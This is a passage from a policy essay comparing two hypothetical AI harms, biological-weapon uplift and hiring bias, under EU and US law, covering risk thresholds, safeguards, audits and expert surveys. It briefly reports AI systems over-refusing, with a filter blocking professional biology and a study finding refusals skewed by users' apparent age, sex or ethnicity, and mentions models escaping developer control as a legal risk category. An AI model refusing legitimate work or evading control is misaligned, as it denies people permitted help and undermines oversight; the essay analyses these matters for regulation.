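In Case B, nine employers who shared their figures could probably find the bias, but one employer alone probably could not. A paired audit needs fewer applications because the two versions of each application differ only in the name, which removes most of the chance variation. If the model reached different decisions on 6% of pairs, favouring one group in 4% and the other in 2%, about 1,200 pairs would be enough to detect the two-point gap.

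The laboratory trial of uplift, with 153 people, had the same problem, but it is much harder to solve there. An auditor can run another 10,000 résumés through a model overnight, whereas recruiting another 10,000 beginners for eight weeks of laboratory work would be impractical, and it would be unwise to give that many people the practice.

### Harm beyond what already exists

Uplift trials measure marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. Marginal risk fits Case A well because blocking a model's answers protects nobody if a library book would help an attacker just as much.

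The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* uses the same reasoning in two places. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable one. It also lets a company skip some requirements, such as outside testing for a given risk, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk.

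Marginal comparisons can let risk creep upwards. If each new model is only 20% riskier than the last, every increase looks minor, but after ten releases the risk is about six times as great. The Code guards against this by requiring the new model's scores on relevant tests to be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin, but it allows companies to disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

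In Case B, the alternative to the model is human recruiters, who also discriminate. Suppose they had a five-point gap, so that 10,000 members of the group missed an interview each year, and switching to the model cut that number to 6,000. The model's marginal harm would then be negative, and if a regulator banned it, the group would lose 4,000 interviews a year. That is a serious reason to keep the model, but it does little to justify leaving the remaining gap, which the software firm can close while keeping the improvement.

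The average also hides who gains and who loses. Suppose half of the group's 200,000 applications used to go to employers with a ten-point gap and half to employers with none. After the switch, every employer has a three-point gap. Applicants to the biased employers gain 7,000 interviews and applicants to the fair ones lose 3,000, so the second group is worse off even though discrimination has fallen overall. In court, an employer accused of discrimination has to explain how it treated this applicant compared with others, and can't defend itself by showing that its previous recruiter was worse.

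The Code's rules on reference models could also let a company skip independent testing for discrimination, even if it had listed discrimination as a systemic risk. A model that went on the market before the Code appeared can serve as a reference if the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If nobody looked for hiring bias in a company's 2024 model, the company has no such grounds. The model's successor, with the same three-point gap, could then count as similarly safe and go without the independent testing.

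### Capability tiers and other criteria

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a company to settle in advance how it will decide, once it has its evidence, whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified systemic risks, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. For other systemic risks, it may use "other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria" if tiers are unsuitable.

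For Case A, a company might set one tier where a model matches virologists on a knowledge test. It might set a higher tier where beginners with the model succeed in the laboratory twice as often as those without it. Each tier would require stronger safeguards. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin for uncertain evidence and later improvements. The laboratory trial illustrates the need for this margin, because its estimate of 1.4 is below the higher tier but the plausible range extends above it. A cautious company would therefore prepare the higher tier's safeguards.

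Tiers suit Case B badly. A more capable model isn't necessarily more biased, so tiers based on capability may not track the harm at all. Tiers based on bias would be worse, because a company whose model had a three-point gap would have to define a tier it hadn't reached, such as five points, and would in effect be announcing how much more discrimination it would allow before taking the next step. A better criterion would be that, in common uses, the model has no gap that the company can detect but can't justify.

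Companies may use other criteria because one kind of standard won't fit every systemic risk. But this gives critics of the single category only limited support, because the process is the same for every risk. Whichever criteria a company uses, it has to write them down and justify them, and it may proceed with the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. The exception also doesn't separate catastrophic harms from diffuse ones, since companies have to use tiers for harmful manipulation too.

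A company must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, but the two standards, "below the second biological tier" and "no unjustified gap in hiring", can't be added together. The only sensible way to combine them is to require both, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on the other. The Code allows this reading but doesn't require it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although fixing the criteria early stops them from relaxing the standard just before a release (CSET, 2025). This safeguard is useful in Case A, where no law sets an acceptable probability of a pandemic. In Case B, discrimination law already sets a standard, which a company would have to meet even if its own framework were looser.

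### Whether a rights violation can be acceptable

Accepting a one in 10,000 yearly chance of Case A means accepting the risk of a disaster that probably won't happen and whose victims nobody can name in advance. Accepting a gap of up to two points in Case B would mean accepting up to 4,000 unfair rejections every year, so a threshold for a constant harm sets how much harm is allowed rather than how likely it is.

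Karen Yeung, a legal scholar at the University of Birmingham, is among those who question whether companies can manage risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to health and safety. Article 9 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to reduce both kinds of risk until what remains is "acceptable". An engineer can reasonably say that a bridge has an acceptable chance of collapse, but it sounds wrong to tell a rejected applicant that she is one of an acceptable number of people who suffer discrimination, because a right is supposed to protect her even when few people suffer it.

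EU law on indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that disadvantage a group, supports this view. Such a rule must serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, so its legality depends more on the reasons for it than on the size of the gap it produces. A court hiring interpreters may test their command of the official language even if the test produces a 20-point gap between ethnic groups. Requiring warehouse workers to pass the same test may be unjustifiable even if the gap is only two points.

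The EU's Court of Justice has moved away from judging such cases by the size of the gap between groups. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), it considered an employment rule that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet, and said the difference did not appear considerable. The ratio, about nine-tenths, is the same as in Case B. The Court added that a smaller gap could still count if it lasted a long time. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, and at less than two metres elsewhere, saying it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court held that a disadvantage doesn't have to be serious or obvious to count as indirect discrimination, and told the Bulgarian court to check whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less harmful way.

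The opposing argument is that rights law already involves weighing competing interests. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows governments to limit most rights if the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. The justification test for indirect discrimination is also a proportionality test. Life is a fundamental right too, yet governments allow driving and don't regard every road death as a violation. Their duty is to take reasonable steps to protect people. On this argument, Case A is as much a matter of rights as Case B, and the word "acceptable" applies to both.

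That is right, but proportionality differs from a threshold. A threshold is met if the total is small enough. Proportionality requires that the person who bears the burden could be given a good reason for it, and the fact that only 4,000 people were affected is not a good reason. In Case B the software firm has no good reason, because it can correct the bias and keep the tool. The interpreters' employer has one, however many people fail the test.

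A numerical threshold is still useful in Case B if regulators use it to decide when to investigate, not what to permit. No audit can prove that a gap is exactly zero, and a regulator can't pursue every difference of a tenth of a point. It could investigate any gap above one point and ask the company to explain it. A company below that threshold would not be investigated for the time being, but it would have no right to keep the bias. In Case A, the threshold must also determine what is permitted, because investigation cannot reduce the chance of an attack to zero, and somebody must eventually decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

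### Acting before proof

The evidence for Case A will probably stay uncertain until it is too late to act on it. A government that demanded conclusive proof that models make a pandemic more likely might not get it until a pandemic happened. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore appeals to the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act before the science is complete, and tells companies to consider how quickly models are spreading and improving. Hacker and colleagues cite writers who see the Act's whole "systemic risk" label as a precaution under uncertainty rather than a response to an identified threat to a system.

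Critics reply that precaution can also cause harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Tight restrictions on AI models' answers to biology questions could delay a vaccine, and the delay could lead to deaths that no one would trace to the restrictions. The laboratory trial gives the critics some support. A government that restricted models in the summer of 2025 because of the median forecast of a 27% success rate would have relied on a figure five times too high.

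But forecasters also expected the virology test result at least five years later than it came, so errors run in both directions, and they are not equally harmful. A company can remove a filter in a week if it turns out to be unnecessary. In its 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle, the European Commission said that measures should be proportionate and take account of costs and benefits, and that authorities should review them as the science improves. For Case A, this suggests time-limited restrictions. A company could, for example, keep a filter until it has repeated the laboratory trial with the current model and enough participants to detect a doubling.

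Discrimination law also allows action before full proof. If an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the EU's 2000 directive shifts the burden of proof to the employer, who must show that it treated people equally. A regulator could shift the burden in the same way on the basis of statistics, but this would again risk false alarms. If 500 fair employers each published their interview rates, about 25 would show a statistically significant gap at the 5% level by chance alone.

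Requiring the same result two years running would cut the 25 to about one, but it would also miss nearly all the biased employers in Case B. With 400 applicants from each group, a test at a single employer has only about a 15% chance of detecting the three-point gap, so roughly 75 of 500 biased employers would fail it in the first year and about a dozen in both. Testing the model across all the employers together would avoid this problem. With 200,000 applicants in each group, the test would almost certainly detect even a half-point gap. The software firm and the provider could then have to explain the gap, since they are better placed to correct it.

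## Which safeguards reduce which harm

Which safeguards will work depends on the steps between the model and the harm, and on who controls each step. In the 13 frameworks that *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviewed, the most common kind of measure was testing and auditing, with 127 entries, or 15% of the total. But testing prevents harm only if someone acts on the results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that for some risks, it remains uncertain how well the available measures work.

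### From the model to a pandemic

The attacker in Case A needs advice, materials, a working virus and a population in which it can spread. The model supplies only the advice, so several of the opportunities to stop the attack don't involve AI.

| Step | Safeguard | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model that knows dangerous biology | Leaving some material out of the training data, testing before release | Provider, with outside testers |
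| A user asks for help | Refusals, filters, fuller access only for vetted researchers | Provider |
| Someone copies the model | Protection of the weights | Provider |
| The attacker orders materials | Screening of DNA orders and customers | DNA manufacturers, and governments that can require it |
| The virus spreads | Early detection, vaccines, protective equipment | Health services and governments |

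A provider can train its model to refuse dangerous requests. It can also run a separate filter that blocks some questions and answers. Vetted access gives researchers who prove their identity and purpose a version that answers more questions.

These safeguards depend on the provider keeping control of the model's weights, because anyone else who holds them can run the model without the provider's filter. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* therefore requires signatories to protect the weights until they publish or delete them. The protection must hold against insiders and against outside groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, as nuclear operators are for harm that third parties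 cause if poor security made it possible.

Laboratories often order DNA from specialist manufacturers, which can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. These checks work whichever model the attacker used, so they help even when the model came from the one company in ten that has no filter.

If three safeguards each stop 80% of attackers and fail independently, fewer than one attacker in 100 gets past all three. But if the same weakness defeats all three, as it might if a company trained its refusals and its filters on the same examples, about one in five gets through. Safeguards can have a common exposure, as banks can, which is a reason to put some of them outside the AI company.

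The biosecurity forecasting survey by Williams and colleagues gives a rough idea of what such a combination might achieve. The specialists' median estimate of the yearly chance of a large epidemic fell from 1.5% to 0.4% on the assumption that companies kept the most capable models under their own control with strong safeguards and suppliers had to screen DNA orders and customers. That drop would cancel nearly all of the increase that the specialists expected from AI, but the estimate is an opinion about measures that nobody has tried together.

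Health services can still act if every other safeguard fails. Masks, isolation and vaccines that cut transmission by 40% would end an outbreak in which each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, whether or not the outbreak was natural.

### From the model to a rejection letter

In Case B, the model, the screening tool and the employer all contribute to each decision, and any of them can increase or reduce the bias.

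| Step | Safeguard | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model that favours some groups | Better training data, bias tests for common uses | Provider |
| A software firm builds the screening tool | Choosing or adapting the model, comparing pass rates | Software firm |
| An employer uses the tool | Limits on use, regular audits, human review | Employer |
| Many employers rely on the same model | Several different models, audits of pooled results | Employers, software firms, regulator |
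| An applicant gets a rejection | Explanation, a fresh decision, compensation | Employer, regulator, courts |

Limiting use is the simplest of these safeguards. A provider's terms could forbid customers from rejecting applicants automatically, or an employer could let the tool sort applications but not discard any. An outright ban would remove this source of bias but leave screening to human recruiters, who may be more biased than the model.

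Audits done where a model is used catch problems that its provider can't see. The software firm may have set a cut-off that disadvantages one group, or an employer may attract different applicants from those in the provider's tests. Replacing one model with several spreads the rejections over more people but doesn't remove a bias that the new models share.

Explanation and redress work one person at a time. Suppose that 5% of the group's 146,000 rejected applicants ask for an explanation, and that the victims of bias are no more likely to ask than anyone else. The employers would receive 7,300 requests, about 300 of them from the 6,000 people who should have had an interview. Most would learn only that their score was below the cut-off, which is true but doesn't show whether bias affected the score.

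An audit has the opposite weakness. It can correct the tool for next year's applicants but doesn't give this year's applicants their interviews back, so the victims need both safeguards.

### When human review helps

Human review improves on the model's decisions only when the reviewer disagrees with the model. If recruiters reread a random tenth of the rejections in Case B, they would see about 600 of the 6,000 wrongly rejected applications. They would reverse those rejections only if they noticed the mistakes and had the power to correct them.

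A US experiment gives reason to doubt that they would notice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers varied how racially biased the recommendations were. Participants who worked without AI, or with neutral AI, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

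When the AI favoured one group, participants followed its preference up to 90% of the time. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* adds that distrusting the AI offered little protection. In some conditions with severe bias, even people who rated the AI as poor shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points.

Evidence from real recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters there search a database of more than 180,000 CVs, and an AI system first offers them a list of suggestions, which they can ignore. The study compared how often qualified men and women appeared on each list. The recruiters' own lists were fairer than the AI's, and the fairest came from recruiters who checked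 the AI's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves.

The two results are compatible. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender from its recruiters, who can also find candidates without the AI by searching the whole database. The American participants had neither advantage, and their experiment included far stronger bias than Case B's three points. The Danish recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the AI's suggestions, often according to how hard the job was to fill, so some of the improvement may come from the kind of job rather than from combining recruiters with the AI.

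For Case B, this suggests that reviewers should be able to bring back applicants the tool rejected, and should assess some applications before seeing its result. The AI Act's postponed hiring rules require employers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a junior recruiter who must justify every disagreement with the software is likely to start accepting its decisions.

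### What a duty on the provider can achieve

The Act's systemic risk duties fall on the model's provider. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that its safety chapter covers models and not AI systems, although providers should consider the software that others may build the model into. The provider controls three of the five steps in Case A and one in Case B, though a correction at that one step reaches every employer at once.

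How much that correction achieves depends on where the bias comes from. If two of the three points came from the model and one from the software firm's decision to mark down gaps in employment, a perfect correction by the provider would prevent 4,000 of the 6,000 missed interviews. Preventing the other 2,000 would still depend on the software firm and the employers. The software firm could also make a provider's fair model unfair by adapting it to records of past hiring.

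Most of the Code's example safety measures, such as filters, refusals and gradual release to vetted users, deal with misuse. Two of the examples would also help in Case B. A provider can clean its training data, and it can offer other companies tools for reducing risk, which could include a ready-made bias audit for firms that build hiring software. The Code doesn't require either measure.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated responsibility for 24 risks on a scale of 1 to 5. They typically gave the developers of general-purpose models a 4 or 5 for nearly all of the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high, while the people affected usually got a 2 or 3. One reason given for these ratings is that deployers or users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms.

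That reasoning is persuasive for Case A, where no employer or software firm stands between the model and the attacker, but much weaker for Case B, where an employer can act before each rejection goes out. A law that regulated only model providers would leave out the people with the best evidence.

### A survey of 76 experts

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of safeguards across both kinds of harm. It reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could take. The experts said whether each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas from Recital 110: weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and discrimination. The table gives the percentage who strongly or somewhat agreed that each of nine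 measures would do so.

| Measure | Weapons | Critical sectors | Democracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and shared security information | 91 | 91 | 72 | 70 |
| Independent audit before release | 87 | 79 | 62 | 79 |
| Risk assessment before release | 86 | 82 | 70 | 78 |
| Whistleblower protection | 75 | 72 | 66 | 70 |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 84 | 68 | 51 | 66 |
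| Restrictions on capabilities | 75 | 72 | 49 | 33 |
| Checks on customers' identity | 70 | 62 | 53 | 39 |
| Advanced information security | 66 | 63 | 49 | 36 |
| Removing knowledge from a trained model | 50 | 37 | 16 | 26 |

The first three measures had more than 60% agreement in every area and appeared most often in the experts' preferred combinations. Whistleblower protection also passed 60% in every area. All four are ways of finding out about a danger. The measures that restrict what a model can do, or who can use it, scored about 30 to 40 points lower for discrimination than for weapons.

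For discrimination, 80% of experts supported giving vetted outside researchers advanced access to the model, more than supported any other measure. Careful selection of training data drew the most "strongly agree" answers for discrimination, at 47%. For weapons, the measure with the most support was incident reporting. The two lists share some of their top measures, but a regulator who copied the whole weapons list into a rule on discrimination would include several measures that most experts did not expect to help.

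The percentages count how many experts expected some benefit, not how large they thought it would be, so a measure that 91% favour may reduce risk less than one that 70% favour. The experts were also asked to picture the best case, in which the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators supervise it. Only about 8% worked in industry, where they might have seen measures fail in practice. All 76 rated all four areas, so specialists in biological weapons also rated the remedies for bias.

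Uuk and colleagues asked only about measures that model providers take, which is the most serious limit for this comparison. Their list left out audits by employers, human review of rejections and compensation for applicants. The low scores for discrimination therefore don't show that it is hard to reduce. Many of the best remedies may have to come from parties other than model providers.

Newer expert estimates suggest that safeguards would help, but don't show which ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% if companies and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and at 12% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. By design, the survey didn't specify those efforts, so one expert may have had DNA screening in mind and another export controls.

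### Safeguards that work against each other

Some safeguards for one harm make the other harder to deal with. The clearest conflict is over openness. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies publish summaries of their risk reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Allowing this is prudent in Case A, but in Case B it would let a provider withhold the bias results that applicants and their lawyers need.

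Publication can also be a safeguard. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. It also cites AI providers that narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. The conflict between publishing information and keeping it confidential is manageable if the rules sort information by its content. A company could publish pass rates by group and the method behind them, but give its biological test results only to the regulator.

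Filters and identity checks can themselves discriminate. Anthropic's filter on Claude Fable 5 makes the model unusable for professional biology, and any exemption for vetted researchers would probably be easiest to get at a well-known university. An equally skilled and honest scientist at a small laboratory in a poorer country might wait longer or be refused. The burden could also depend on users' personal traits. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies. The model refused requests for prohibited information more often when the user appeared to be young, female or Asian American.

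GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the study doesn't show that current filters behave this way, but it does show that a safeguard against Case A needs the kind of test that auditors use for Case B. If a filter wrongly blocked 1% of one group's legitimate questions and 3% of another's, its average accuracy would look good even though the second group's legitimate questions were refused three times as often. The Code encourages companies to develop more precise methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful medical research. Such methods would wrongly block fewer people in every group.

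Monitoring raises a similar problem. A company can spot a would-be attacker by looking for suspicious patterns in conversations, but that means examining the conversations of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Privacy is one of the concerns in Recital 110, and the Code mentions privacy-protecting logging techniques as one way to reduce the intrusion. Bias audits also intrude on privacy because they need data on ethnic origin.

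Variety among models helps the applicants in Case B, but in Case A each additional company with a highly capable model gives an attacker another chance to find a weak safeguard. This conflict is limited because reading job applications doesn't require the most advanced models. A regulator could encourage variety in hiring software without encouraging more companies to offer expert help with virology.

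### Reporting, access, records and whistleblowers

If the four measures that scored well everywhere are all ways of finding out about danger, a shared process should be possible even where the rules differ. But each measure needs some adjustment to work for Case B, and incident reporting needs the most.

The reporting procedure in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already uses one process with different deadlines for different harms. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Every initial report covers the same points, including who was harmed, how it happened and what the company intends to do. However, the deadline runs from the day the company learns of its model's involvement. Investigators would look for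 that involvement after a pandemic, but in Case B the company might never learn of it, so the 15 days might never begin.

US financial disclosures suggest that this weakness is general. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors. The filings mentioned the relevant kind of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. For the group of risks that included discrimination, the figure was 36% to 45%. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of all the incidents.

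For the risk group that includes discrimination and privacy, the share that disclosures missed fell from 76% before 2024 to 30% since. Much of the improvement consists of general warnings that AI may cause such harm. The study also concerns a duty to investors, whereas Europe's incident reports go to the authorities. The true gap is probably wider, though, because the study's incidents come from databases that rely on news coverage, so they exclude biases nobody noticed.

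One remedy is to add a yearly reporting deadline to the shared procedure. Sudden events would still require a report within days, while firms that sell hiring software would send the regulator their pass rates by group every year, even if no one had complained. Both kinds of report could go to the same office in the same format.

Giving outside evaluators access to a model helps with both harms if the right organisations get it. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives independent evaluators free access to a model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. The exception lets one rule serve both harms, since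 results on biological weapons might need a longer delay and results on hiring bias rarely would.

For Case B, though, access to the model isn't enough. Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* describes the study of the pymetrics records as a rare look inside the "black box" of algorithmic hiring. Those records came from the hiring vendor, and testing an underlying model could not have replaced them. If auditors had a right of access only to the model provider, they would not get the most useful data.

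Documentation is easier to share. Kierans and colleagues point to aviation, where developers must keep records that let auditors trace software throughout its life. A model's records could similarly travel down the chain, with the software firm recording how it adapted the model and the employer adding its results. For Case A, the same kind of file would list the model's versions, its test results and who had access to it. Kierans and colleagues also warn that paperwork can hide a danger. Before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese nuclear companies met formal requirements while overlooking what researchers call "uncomfortable knowledge". A complete file on Case B could be just as misleading if nobody had tested for bias.

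Whistleblower protection needs the least adjustment, because an employee can report a weak filter or a hidden bias test in the same way. The Code treats a policy of not retaliating against such employees as one sign of a healthy company, but the provision refers to people who work for the signatory and report "systemic risks" from its models. An engineer at the provider who reported hiring bias would be covered only if the bias counted as systemic. An engineer at the software firm, who is more likely to see the pass rates, would not be covered at all.

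## Other ways to draw the categories

A whistleblower's protection can therefore depend on one law's definition, but other lawmakers and researchers have grouped the same harms differently. The EU's law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), lists systemic risks without defining the term. American states have written separate laws on catastrophe and on discrimination. The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by cause, while a group of academics has put all large-scale harms into one category with 13 subdivisions.

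### A list without a definition

The DSA's risk duties apply to platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU use each month, about a tenth of the population. Article 34 requires these services to assess the systemic risks that arise from their design, functioning or use. The list of risks, quoted in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), covers illegal content and harm to human rights, civic debate, elections and public security. It also covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

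The DSA's human rights entry expressly includes non-discrimination. If a social network's advertising system showed well-paid jobs mostly to men, the company would have to assess that, whether or not its algorithm was advanced. Partly for this reason, Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. The DSA also doesn't require a significant impact on the EU market, although both laws rest on the same treaty power to regulate that market.

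A list still leaves room for disagreement. Hacker and colleagues review criticism that open-ended wording invites political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario describe a "convergence problem", in which different disciplines can legitimately model the same risk in incompatible ways. A computer scientist might judge the job advertisements by how often the system shows them to each sex, while a sociologist might look at what happens to women's careers. A list gives the regulator no basis for choosing between these approaches.

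Case B falls outside the DSA altogether, because a tool that employers use to screen applications isn't an online platform. The DSA partly covers Case A, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI now has to consider how people's use of it could harm public health and security. The DSA also lists discrimination as a risk to assess, but this doesn't protect the applicants in Case B, because the screening tool's provider doesn't have to make that assessment.

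### What the reports and fines have shown

The clearest results so far concern unsafe goods. In May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, for assessing its risks badly. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Independent testers bought goods from the site, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Temu had also not properly assessed how its recommendations and paid influencers might spread illegal products.

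The same standard would help in Case B. A model provider that cited general research on bias, without testing how its own model ranks applicants, would repeat Temu's mistake. A regulator could also copy the test purchases by sending paired applications through the tool. But the Temu case took 19 months from the opening of proceedings to the fine. At Case B's rate, about 9,500 people would miss an interview in that time.

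A company can also report on a harm every year without reducing it. This week the European Commission published preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta can still contest the findings.

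Discrimination has received less attention. *Report Article 35.2 DSA* (2025), the law firm ECIJA's summary of the first EU-wide report on platforms' systemic risks, lists algorithmic discrimination among the frequent problems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS (2026) describes a second report, from July, that particularly emphasizes children and young people.

Companies and enforcers show a similar emphasis. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that child safety dominated this year's reports. They traced four topics through 12 services: guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, identifies children's safety and addictive design features as the Commission's main concerns (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*).

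This shows that naming a harm in the law doesn't secure it much attention, even when the list leaves out pandemics and rogue AI. It doesn't prove that child safety displaced work on discrimination. The EU-wide reports can't easily correct this lack of attention if they rely on the platforms' accounts without checking them. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first report, urges the regulators to examine companies' assessments critically and to draw on research by academics and civil society.

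### Separate laws for catastrophe and discrimination

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

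The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the idea of marginal risk, because it excludes help from a model that consists of information already public in a similar form.

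New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the basis of amendments that brought it close to California's law, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

Case A clearly fits these laws, but Case B fails every part of their test because the bias causes no deaths or property damage and consists of many separate decisions. This exclusion is deliberate, since other laws cover discrimination. For example, California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring tools, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to them.

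Colorado went further in 2024 with an AI Act that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it that May with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027 and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. Those are weak remedies for a bias as small as Case B's.

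Separate laws avoid the EU's dispute over "systemic". California doesn't have to decide whether hiring bias and a pandemic belong in the same category, and each law can use measures that suit the harm it covers. But each law also needs its own political support. The catastrophe laws in California and New York cover a handful of very large companies, while Colorado's original act affected many ordinary employers and software firms, which had reason to oppose it. Postponement isn't unique to separate laws, though, since the EU has also delayed its hiring rules.

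It is too early to compare results. California's catastrophe law has applied for less than a year, and neither the New York law nor Colorado's replacement has taken effect.

### Sorting by cause

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable behaviour and loss of control. Systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, for instance when people who rely on AI tools lose the habit of thinking critically.

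"Systemic" here means that a risk results from the widespread deployment of capable models across society and the economy. By this definition, Case A isn't systemic, however many people die, because it begins with one person's intention to kill. The AI Act uses the word differently, as a footnote points out, and this classification is almost the reverse of the one in the Code of Practice, where weapons are always a systemic risk.

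Case B is harder to place. According to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the 2025 edition listed bias under malfunctions. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The editors wanted to complement other work, including a United Nations scientific panel's, and did not suggest that bias had become less serious. But a government using the 2026 edition as a checklist would not find Case B on it.

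Sorting harms by cause is useful because the cause often suggests the remedy. Filters and identity checks address malicious users, while better testing addresses malfunctions. No filter would stop employers from replacing junior hires with AI, so that harm needs economic policy.

Sorting harms by cause is difficult because many have more than one. In Case A, a malicious person asks for help, but a safeguard has to fail before the model gives it. In Case B, the model malfunctions, and its widespread use turns the fault into thousands of missed interviews. Each case can reasonably go in two categories. This matters little in a scientific report, whose readers can follow a cross-reference, but it would matter a great deal in a law that attached different duties to each cause. In Case A, for example, the company would have a reason to blame the attacker, while the victims' lawyers would have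 a reason to blame the safeguard.

### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* starts from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and reads it broadly. The researchers searched three academic databases for work on AI that used phrases such as "systemic risk", "extinction risk", "structural harm" or "societal impact". Three reviewers read the titles and abstracts of 1,781 documents and selected 86.

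From these they drew 13 categories, listed alphabetically to avoid implying a ranking: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They also identified 50 sources of risk, such as gaps in knowledge, unclear responsibility and harms that people have difficulty perceiving. These sources are often more informative about a case than its category is. In Case B, the main obstacles are unclear responsibility and the difficulty of perceiving the harm.

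The method shows that scholars discuss both kinds of harm in connection with AI, but it can't show that the harms belong together, because anyone who searches for both "extinction risk" and "societal impact" will find both. The team called its taxonomy a first version.

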